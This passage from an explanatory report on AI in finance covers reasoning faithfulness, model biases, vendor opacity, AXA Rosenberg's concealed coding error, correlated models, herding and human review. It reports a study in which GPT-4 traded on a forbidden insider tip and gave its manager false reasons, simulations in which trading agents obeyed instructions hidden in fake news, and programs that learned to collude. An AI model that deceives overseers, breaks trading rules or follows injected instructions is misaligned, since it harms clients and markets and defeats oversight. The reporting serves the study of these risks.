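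A second experiment used no hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered yes both times, each time with a plausible argument. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. An investment firm could easily run the same check by asking whether company A is a better purchase than company B, and then whether B is better than A.

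Some evidence is more encouraging. In August 2025, Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with hints that were too complicated to use without working through them. The models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hint. A long calculation is harder to leave out of the reasoning than a short remark that sways the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for tasks such as building a cash-flow forecast, but less so for a quick judgement about whether a company looks attractive.

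Most of these tests use exam questions, and the models are more than a year old. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) also cautions that the results depend on which classifier is used to judge whether a chain of thought is faithful. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an investment memo is misleading, but they do show that a firm can't assume the memo is accurate.

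*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known financial example of a model concealing its reasons for a decision. GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. It received an insider tip and often traded on it, although management had forbidden this. The model discussed the tip in its private reasoning but gave its manager other reasons for the trade. A reviewer who saw only the report would have approved an illegal trade that could have been caught using the full record of the agent's messages and reasoning.

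### Preferences for certain companies

A language model may also favour some investments before it is given any evidence about them. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) tested six models by giving them arguments for both buying and selling shares. Four of the models had statistically significant preferences for some sectors. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly favoured larger companies, which could lead a fund to overlook good small ones.

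The experiment also compared momentum (buying what has recently risen) with the contrarian strategy of buying what has fallen. The models tended to favour the contrarian strategy. They also showed confirmation bias, keeping their first judgement as evidence against it increased. This matters more to a reviewer than a fixed preference does, because she may assume that an agent given new information will reassess its recommendation.

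*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) measured how much money models assigned to each product when asked what to invest in. Several favoured the same companies, such as Apple and Microsoft, and Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of the money into Apple. A fund that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would also have held a lot of Apple in early 2025, but only about 7% of its money would have been in the company.

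A company's country can also bias a model's forecast. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research in which models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies because of gaps in their training data. A reviewer reading one of these forecasts would probably see an ordinary argument about sales and margins, with no sign of the bias.

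Human analysts have favourites too, and don't always admit to them, but a firm can test a model much more thoroughly than a person. It could submit the same accounts 100 times under the names of large and small companies, and then with no name. A difference in the recommendations may be justified, because a well-known name carries real information about a company's reputation. But if the recommendation changes from sell to buy and the memo never mentions reputation, the reviewer has learned that the memo left out the name's effect on the recommendation.

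### What vendors keep to themselves

Customers cannot understand even a simple formula if they aren't allowed to see it. For example, landlords could not adjust SafeRent's tenant scores to account for a housing voucher, and the government gained the ability to inspect RealPage's code only through a settlement.

Financial firms increasingly depend on systems they didn't build. Outside suppliers provided 17% of the AI uses that UK firms reported in 2022 and, according to the Bank of England, about a third in 2024. In the 2026 survey, they provided 39% of AI systems. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of the firms using AI in 2024 had only a "partial understanding" of it, and named bought-in systems as one cause. In 2026, firms were still about three times as likely to rely on deep technical understanding for their own systems as for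 those from suppliers.

For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, according to Legal 500. Vendor assurance can range from a thorough independent audit to marketing material, and some of these firms presumably ran their own tests too. A contract mostly helps after something has gone wrong, when it may entitle the firm to compensation. A portfolio manager can't use it to find out why the system recommended a sale.

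Lewis Silkin says the terms that firms increasingly negotiate include audit rights, information about training data and a model's limitations, and control over updates. Control over updates matters because if a supplier replaces the model in March, the firm's tests from January were done on a system it no longer uses.

A firm can learn a good deal about a system without the vendor's help. It can test the system on buildings whose sale prices it already knows, or change one input at a time, as in the example of the departing tenant. These tests require only enough access to run the system repeatedly, so the firm should secure that access before it signs the contract.

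### The coding error at AXA Rosenberg

Clients depend on an investment manager's assurances much as the manager depends on a vendor's. AXA Rosenberg, part of the French insurer AXA, chose shares for its clients with a model that its co-founder Barr Rosenberg created. In January 2007, programmers introduced an error that exposed clients to excess risk, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011). Nobody found the error until June 2009.

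According to a February 2011 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the error disabled one of the model's key components for managing risk. The error arose because some parts of the risk model supplied figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the program that assembled the portfolios did not convert them. The program therefore gave too little weight to common factors, the influences that move many shares at once, such as trouble in a whole industry.

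In a simplified example, a portfolio has a 3% risk from individual companies and an independent 4% risk from common factors. Independent risks combine as √(3² + 4²), so the total is 5%. If the program receives the 4% as 0.04 and treats it as 0.04%, it calculates a total of about 3%. It will then buy shares that a working program would have rejected as too risky.

Senior managers learned of the error in June 2009. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* reports that they did not disclose it or fix it immediately, and that a senior official told others to keep quiet. The firm took five months to correct the code. It told clients on 15 April 2010, after the SEC had begun to examine the problem. PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges Quant Manager With Fraud* reports that clients had already raised concerns about poor performance, which the firm had blamed on market volatility.

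The SEC put clients' losses at $217 million. The firm and two affiliates agreed to repay that sum, pay a $25 million penalty and hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing. In September 2011 the SEC charged Rosenberg, saying he "chose concealment over candor". He agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The firm later settled a lawsuit by investors for another $65 million.

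### Would an explanation have caught it?

An explanation based on the model's design would have made the problem harder to find, because it would have described risk controls that no longer worked. A portfolio manager could have sincerely given a client this outdated account of how the model balanced returns against risk. Explaining individual purchases wouldn't have helped much either, because the excess risk came from the portfolio as a whole.

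An attribution calculated from the running code might have revealed the error. It would have divided the portfolio's estimated risk among its sources and shown far too little coming from common factors. But someone would have had to request this breakdown and know roughly how much risk common factors should contribute.

Testing was the more direct way to find the error. In the example, doubling the common-factor risk to 8% should raise the total from 5% to about 8.5%, but the faulty program would still calculate about 3%. A programmer could have run that test before release without understanding the rest of the model. The employee who discovered the real error reportedly also used a test, comparing the existing risk model's results with those of a new version.

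Monitoring the returns wasn't enough to reveal the coding error, because it coincided with the 2008 financial crisis. Almost every share portfolio lost money that year, so it was easy to blame the crisis for losses that came partly from the code.

The firm had its finding by June 2009, but clients stayed exposed because the people who received it chose to hide it, which no test could have prevented. Firms can reduce the risk of concealment by sending test results to someone who neither built the model nor depends on its reputation, such as a compliance officer who reports to the board.

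### Explainable decisions or compensating controls

Supervisors and campaigners disagree about how much a firm should have to explain. The strict view is that a firm should be able to explain every decision that a system makes or supports. Finance Watch, a European public-interest group, called for robust requirements in its response to the Financial Stability Board. It argued that customers, investors and regulators may struggle to detect errors, bias or wider risks if firms can't adequately explain AI-driven credit assessments and investment products.

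The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good practice in October 2026 that include controls to ensure that firms can explain decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. But the regulator accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes. It wants consumers to know when a firm uses AI, what the AI does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. It also criticises firms that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes.

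The Financial Stability Board gives firms more choice. Under its draft practice, quoted in Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, firms would, "if appropriate and feasible", adopt more explainable AI or consider compensating controls such as testing, monitoring and narrower use. The final guidance of October 2026 kept this choice but made the intensity of human oversight depend partly on how explainable a system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report. The wording is loose enough that a firm could consider compensating controls and adopt none. The practices aren't new international standards, though Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence supervisors.

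In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would have to reproduce the model itself. She also argued that simpler models often perform about as well on data with meaningful inputs, such as incomes and debts. If so, a lender loses little accuracy by choosing a model that its staff can understand.

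Compensating controls are easier to justify where the simpler model is clearly worse. A statistical trading model may be right on only 51% of its trades, so an explanation of one trade would give a reviewer almost no basis for refusing it. She could judge the model much better from the results of 10,000 trades. A firm could also use an opaque valuation model to choose which 50 of its 1,000 buildings to inspect, but forbid it to set sale prices. An unexplained error would then waste an inspector's time but would not cause the firm to sell a building at the wrong price.

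A person refused a flat or a loan needs the specific reasons to check whether the system used the right information. Even a score that is right for 95% of applicants may have counted someone else's debts as hers. Supervisors could therefore reasonably require an explanation for each decision about a tenant or borrower, but accept testing instead for trades in liquid shares. A large property sale falls in between because no applicant needs an explanation, but the sale is costly to reverse and the committee has time to ask for reasons and check them against the lease.

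Compensating controls also have to be the firm's own, or at least independent of the supplier. If a firm can't explain a vendor's system, the vendor's word that it works is not enough, because the firm can't check that either. The firm should at least be able to run its own tests before it relies on the system's recommendations to manage a building or a client's money.

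## Can many systems make the same mistake at once?

Even thorough tests of a firm's own system won't show what other firms' systems are doing. If one fund sells £20 million of shares by mistake, other investors will usually buy them at a slightly lower price, but if fifty funds sell for the same reason in the same minute, there may be hardly any buyers left. Economists call it herding when many investors make the same trade at the same time.

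Some herding is imitation, as when an investor sees others selling, assumes they know something, and sells too. Systems that use the same data or work in the same way can also herd without watching one another, because they reach the same conclusion. Hiding other traders' orders from an agent would prevent imitation, but similar agents would still sell together. A sell-off can involve both kinds of herding if similar programs sell first and programs that sell when prices fall then join in.

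### How systems come to trade alike

Even very different models can make the same mistake if they share data. If a data supplier records a company's debt as £900 million instead of £90 million, every model that reads the figure may recommend selling the company's shares.

Firms may also share a model, by buying the same risk software or building their agents on the same language model. AXA Rosenberg's coding error harmed one manager's clients, but it would have distorted portfolios at fifty managers if it had been in a product they all used. The Bank of England's October survey also found that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. Sharing a data centre is more likely to cause systems to fail together than to make the same trade, though a faulty software update could cause either.

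Systems with similar objectives can make the same trades at once even if the firms using them share no software. When volatility rises, for example, every fund that targets a fixed level of volatility has to sell shares.

Common risk limits can force sales even when nobody has changed their mind about an investment. Suppose a fund owns £5 billion of shares, bought with £1 billion of its own money and £4 billion of borrowed money, and its lender caps its holdings at five times its own money. If prices fall 2%, the fund loses £100 million. It now has £900 million of its own, so it may hold only £4.5 billion of shares. It has to sell £400 million, or about 8%, of the £4.9 billion it still owns. If ten such funds own the same shares, they sell £4 billion between them, which lowers the price again and triggers more sales.

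The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a recent case in which hedge funds in many countries had borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies in government bonds. Market contacts suggested that the funds' selling contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The effect on other markets, including the UK's, was limited.

### Counting independent opinions

A firm might hope to avoid a shared mistake by asking several models. How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of independent opinions among *n* models is

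n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging the models' estimates. If each model's error has variance σ², the average has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is how many models with uncorrelated errors would give an equally accurate average. The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate and that every pair's errors have the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | 10 models are worth | 100 models are worth |
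|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each of ten valuation models has a typical error of 5%. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the models reduces the typical error to 1.6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, averaging reduces it only to 4.2%. Adding another 90 models barely helps, because the effective number of independent models can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.5 here.

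A correlation this high is realistic for language models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A firm can build some disagreement into its own process. Ang and colleagues did this with the agent that builds a portfolio as different as possible from the others. But if fifty funds ran that system, those agents might all propose much the same portfolio.

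### What a reviewer inside one firm can't see

Suppose investors normally trade £500 million of a company's shares a day, and a manager's rules allow her to sell up to 5% of that, or £25 million. Her system recommends selling £20 million. She checks the data, finds the reasoning sound and approves the order. Nine managers at other firms do the same. Together the ten have approved sales of £200 million, or 40% of a normal day's trading, but no firm could detect a mistake by its own manager.

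She can't look up the other nine orders, because funds keep their trading plans secret, and agreeing with competitors on when to sell could break competition law. Even if she guesses what they are doing, she has little reason to wait. Her clients may get 2% less than the current price if she sells immediately, but 10% less if she lets the others sell first. Her duty to her clients therefore gives her a strong reason to sell early, which makes the fall worse for everyone.

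Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said supervisors must ask whether firms use models well and "whether the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered sudden, heavy losses. These funds bought shares their models rated cheap and bet against shares rated expensive, so they expected to be fairly safe whether the market rose or fell.

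In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the losses. They didn't have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which each day bought shares that had done badly the day before and bet against those that had done well. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. These losses total 6.85%, and a fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple its gains and losses would have lost about 27%. The American share market rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so someone watching only the main index would have seen nothing wrong on those days.

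Khandani and Lo suggested that one or more large funds had quickly closed their positions, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Their sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. To close their bets against other shares, they had to buy those shares, which raised prices that similar funds had bet would fall. The similar funds lost money on both kinds of bet, and many had to reduce their holdings to satisfy lenders or their own risk limits, which caused losses at other funds.

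The simulated strategy regained 5.92% on Friday 10 August, which suggests that the forced trading had mostly ended. Funds that had kept their positions recovered much of what they had lost, while those that had sold on Thursday missed the rebound. Goldman Sachs announced the following Monday, after the rebound, that it and other investors were putting $3 billion into one of its funds.

The explanation is a hypothesis, though it fits the pattern of losses well. The funds shared a way of choosing investments and a reliance on borrowed money, but each had written its own programs and guarded them closely. A supervisor who checked for common software would therefore probably have found little overlap.

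### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. According to Wang and Saxena, the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

The fullest official account is a joint report from September 2010 by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets. At 2:32 pm, when traders were already nervous, a large fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

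High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading increased the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

At 2:45:28 pm, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling because firms that normally stood ready to buy had systems that paused trading when prices moved sharply. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but so many firms paused at once that some shares traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their levels shortly before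 the crash.

Investigators still disagree about how much blame the first seller deserves, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in the same futures that day. But the episode shows that automatic limits can protect a firm and harm the market, because although stopping a seller helps to steady the price, the limits can also stop buyers and make it collapse.

### Do more capable models act more alike?

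In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So, Lo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same danger in language models. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model in each scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and measured how far the remaining parts moved together across the 21 possible pairs of models.

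The correlation was higher when both models in a pair were more capable. Capability, measured by general tests unrelated to trading, accounted for about half the variation between pairs, after controlling for whether the same company had made both models. Having the same developer made no significant difference. A firm that gets a second opinion from another supplier's model may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

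The researchers also estimated how much disagreement would remain if a firm averaged an unlimited number of such models. The variance of the unexplained part would fall from 0.021 for a single model to 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging any number of them would reduce the variance by at most as much as averaging 2.1 independent models.

The evidence for the link with capability is thin. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can influence much of the result. A weak model that answers erratically won't correlate with the others, so some of the increase may just reflect that better models follow the scenario more closely. The unexplained part isn't all error, because a good trader would also pay attention to analysts' views. Ross and colleagues cite broader evidence that points the same way, including a study of more than 350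 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

They then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. Acting alike helped here because the models were mostly right. The most capable of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, left the largest remaining pricing error because it traded the most cautiously.

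The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

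The false messages also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they follow instructions hidden in the news. Following such instructions is a real weakness, but a firm could reduce it by keeping commentary separate from instructions. Mixed but honest news didn't cause the same damage.

### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena studied how many similar agents it would take to crash a market. They first recorded how three newer models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) managed a single holding. All three sold the whole holding after one fake headline. The models did the same when shown the forged press release that cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

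In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided in this way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. A human trader who believed the headline might have sold in stages, or acted slowly enough for the company to deny it first.

The agents could also worsen a fall they hadn't started. When 400 agents used a model that sold as prices fell, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

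The trading pause that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash didn't help, as it didn't start in any of 300 simulated runs with a fake headline. For large companies, it normally starts when a share's price has been stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a permitted range, usually 5% either side of its recent average. Two controls at the level of the agents did remove both effects: an automatic halt that froze orders without waiting for the language model, and a hard limit on losses outside the model. Both worked across 15 variations of the simulation. The design of such limits matters, since risk limits forced funds to sell in August 2007.

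The figure of 400 doesn't apply to a real market, where the effect depends on how much money the agents control and how easily other investors can absorb their orders. Wang and Saxena note that the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Suppose 1% of them each held $1,000 of shares in the same small company, and investors normally traded $5 million of those shares a day. If all 1,500 agents tried to sell at once, their $1.5 million of orders would equal 30% of a normal day's trading and arrive within moments, but the same orders would hardly affect Apple's share price.

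### An experiment in which models herded less

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee reported a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff study. They repeated a well-known laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Participants trade an asset one after another, and each receives a private clue about its value and can see the price and the earlier trades. A participant herds if she ignores her own clue to follow the others.

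The models relied mostly on their own clues and herded less than people had. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by investors following the crowd. In some variations, though, telling the models to maximise profit could make them herd when following the others was the profitable choice.

This doesn't contradict the work on correlated models, because Hansen and Lee tested imitation and gave each agent a separate clue. Suppose a clue is right 70% of the time. If 100 agents each follow their own clue, about 70 will trade in the right direction and 30 in the wrong one, and many of their trades will offset. If all 100 follow one shared clue, the whole group will be wrong 30% of the time. Following the clue instead of the crowd makes an agent safer in the first case but doesn't protect it in the second. Real agents that read the same news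 are closer to the second case.

### What a simulated market can show

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and which controls would interrupt it. They are much weaker evidence of how often the mechanism would occur, because the researchers choose who trades and how easily the price moves. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the price change equals the average order per agent multiplied by a number the researchers set. Doubling that number doubles the effect of the same mistake. The formula uses the average order, so a thousand identical agents move the price no more than ten do, and the simulation can't show how many would be dangerous.

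The simulated markets also lack some of the people who would limit a crash. An investor who knows a company well might buy its shares after a 10% fall because she can see that the headline is false, and a broker might block agents that are behaving strangely. But real markets also have dangers that a simulation with only one share leaves out. A fund that can't sell what it wants to may sell something else, spreading the losses to investors who never owned the first share.

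A simulation is more convincing if it reproduces past crashes and recoveries that the researchers didn't use to build it. Testing the systems that firms actually use would be better still. A supervisor could send the same 64 scenarios to fifty firms and compare the orders their systems propose. Ross and colleagues recommend audits of this kind, which measure how similar the models in a group are. No single firm could carry one out, because it would need its competitors' results.

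### Programs that learn to hold back together

Trading programs can also learn to coordinate without sharing data or exchanging messages. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated programs that learn by trial and error and have better information than the rest of the market.

Such programs can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two programs correctly value a $100 share at $110, each share they buy raises the price by 4 cents, and they pay the final price for all their shares. If both buy 90 shares, the price reaches $107.20 and each makes $252. If both buy 50, the price reaches only $104 and each makes $300. But if one buys 90 and the other 50, the first makes $396 and the second $220, so each can earn more by buying 90 instead of 50.

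Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs learned to hold back instead of trading more for extra profit. In the first, few other traders were disturbing the price, so an unexpected price move suggested that a rival had traded too much. The programs learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which removed the rival's extra profit and made holding back worthwhile.

In noisier markets, the programs couldn't detect what a rival had done, but a flaw in how they learned still led to the same result. Heavy trading sometimes produced a large loss by chance. A program that made such a loss lowered its estimate of that strategy's value and seldom tried it again, even if the strategy was profitable on average. All the programs became too cautious, which kept profits high.

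In both cases, prices reflected less of the programs' information, and other investors found it harder to trade at a fair price. An investigator looking for an agreement would find no messages between the firms. However, the programs were simple and trained for a very long time in a stable market. Competitors in a real market change their methods, which may prevent this behaviour from developing.

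Learned coordination can also harm the programs' own results. The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with money in a fund decided whether to withdraw it. Programs that learned by trial and error withdrew together even when the fund could have survived everyone leaving, and all ended up worse off. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that the researchers linked this partly to the programs avoiding choices that had gone badly before.

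Language models coordinated less in the European Central Bank experiment. Models given identical instructions often made different assumptions about what the others would do, which made the outcome harder to predict. Ross and colleagues' correlations are based on averages of five answers, which remove much of this variation, so copies of one model may act less alike than those correlations suggest.

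### The Bank of England's assessment

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on the 26 November 2026 assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole UK financial system. The Committee judged that firms still made limited use of AI agents in the functions the system depends on. But it warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

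The report adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it can be to control agents, both individually and in interacting groups. It also says that shared technologies and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and react alike under stress. A year later, the Committee said that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly, as CNA reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In November 2026, Committee member Jonathan Hall also raised the possibility of trading agents colluding, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

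Much of the research is still under way. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements are using simulated markets to study agents that act as portfolio managers. The work should help officials decide whether they need new market-wide controls. In June, Breeden mentioned circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

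The Committee's judgement that current use is limited seems right for agents that place their own trades. But agents can cause herding without trading, because many firms use them to support human decisions. If a hundred portfolio managers read similar memos from similar models and then sell, the Bank's survey would count a hundred human decisions, because it measures autonomy and can't detect the similarity between the memos.

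### When the asset takes months to sell

Although property can't be sold within a minute, its owners can all decide to sell in the same quarter, for example when distress alerts multiply in a downturn. Investors can also herd by refusing to buy. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Zillow, Opendoor and two similar companies all suspended their purchases within days. Owners who had counted on a quick sale to one of them lost all four options at once.

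Herding can affect valuations long before many buildings are sold. Suppose an owner has a £6.2 million loan on a £10 million building, and the lender allows the loan to reach 65% of the building's value. A neighbour in financial trouble sells cheaply, and the valuation model that most local lenders use cuts its estimates by 5%. The owner's building is now worth £9.5 million by the model's estimate, and the loan is 65.3% of that. She has broken the loan's terms even though her rents haven't changed. If several lenders demand repayment, their borrowers' forced sales will seem to confirm the lower estimates. Rent-setting software used by many landlords can similarly influence them all before any of them sells a building.

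Property funds can speed up this slow problem because some let investors withdraw money daily, even though selling a building takes months. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, so many investors asked for their money that Standard Life, Aviva and M&G suspended withdrawals from their property funds within two weeks. Those investors were mostly people or their advisers. If automated agents managed their savings, the requests could arrive within minutes, while the buildings would still take months to sell.

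The slower pace gives a lender time to question a low valuation before acting on it. But no exchange can pause the property market for five seconds while buyers return, and few owners know how many others are preparing to sell. An investment committee may spend weeks on a sale and not learn until it sees the offers that four similar buildings came onto the market in the same month.

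## Does human review make the decisions better?

A reviewer can't see what other firms are about to sell, but she may still catch her own system's mistakes. She may also reject correct recommendations. Review improves decisions only if catching the mistakes is worth more than the correct recommendations she rejects and the time she spends.

Researchers have compared people alone, systems alone and the two together in share forecasting, lending and many laboratory tasks. People usually decide better with a system's help than without it. But the combination often does worse than the system alone, because people override the system in the wrong cases.

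### People, systems and combinations

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

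| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

A firm that introduces a model with human review will therefore probably see better decisions than before. It may credit the reviewers, although the model alone might have done better still.

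One study in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. If so, human review helps most with decisions that the firm's staff already make well without the system.

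The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the tasks did not involve investment. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Combining people and AI did the most harm on tasks where the AI outperformed people, and newer systems presumably do so on more tasks.

### Hedge funds run by people and by rules

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic hedge funds with discretionary ones, where people make the daily decisions. The data covered more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014, including funds that had closed. The study classified a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm" or "statistical", and as discretionary otherwise.

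They then subtracted the part of each group's return that came from well-known sources, such as a general rise in share prices. The last column of the table shows the remaining return divided by its volatility. Macro funds bet on broad movements in currencies, interest rates and other markets.

| Type of fund | Remaining yearly return, after fees | Volatility | Return per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
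| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Harvey and his co-authors concluded that the two approaches performed about equally well after adjusting for volatility. The ratios slightly favour the systematic funds, but chance could easily produce gaps of this size over 18 years. All four had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so they had an interest in showing that investors were wrong to avoid them.

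The study is decent evidence that a fund can keep up with its rivals without a person approving each trade. It is weaker evidence about the effect of human review. Many discretionary managers use models, and people design systematic funds and can switch them off, so the study compares two kinds of firm rather than the same recommendations with and without a reviewer.

### Share analysts and a model

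Forecasts allow a closer comparison because a person and a model can predict the same figure on the same day. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built a model that used company accounts, industry data and economic figures available just before each analyst's forecast. Their draft covered about 948,000 one-year-ahead share price forecasts by 11,341 analysts.

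Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) reports that, in the published version of the study, the model beat analysts in 54.5% of forecasts between 2001 and 2018. The model did best when companies published a lot of information. Analysts tended to win when a company's value lay in research or skilled staff, its industry was changing quickly, or it was at risk of financial distress.

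The researchers then gave the model the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. This combined version beat the original model in 54.8% of forecasts, according to Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarises academic research. The researchers wrote in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) that it beat the analysts in 57.8%. It helped more with extreme errors, avoiding about 90% of the analysts' and 40% of the original model's.

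This result shows that analysts have information the model lacks, and it is often cited in favour of keeping people involved. But the analysts could not veto anything. The model weighted their opinions, which is the reverse of human review. A firm might therefore get more from its analysts by feeding their views into a model than by letting them veto its output.

Ye (2025), in *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, extended the comparison to 47 share markets, using forecasts of company earnings up to a year ahead. People still forecast better than the machine-learning models, though the models had improved faster since 1985. People also did relatively better in countries with richer and more open information, which seems at odds with the finding that the American model did best where public information was plentiful. Ye attributes this to analysts in open countries being able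 to learn more about the context behind the figures. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it used the same fairly standard methods in every market, so a stronger model might close the gap.

### Why backtests flatter language models

The models in these forecasting studies learned only from information available before each forecast, so they had no unfair advantage over the analysts. Language models usually lack this safeguard when they are tested on past data, or backtested. If a researcher gives a model trained in 2025 a cruise line's accounts from January 2020 and asks whether to buy the shares, the model may advise against buying because its training data describe the pandemic.

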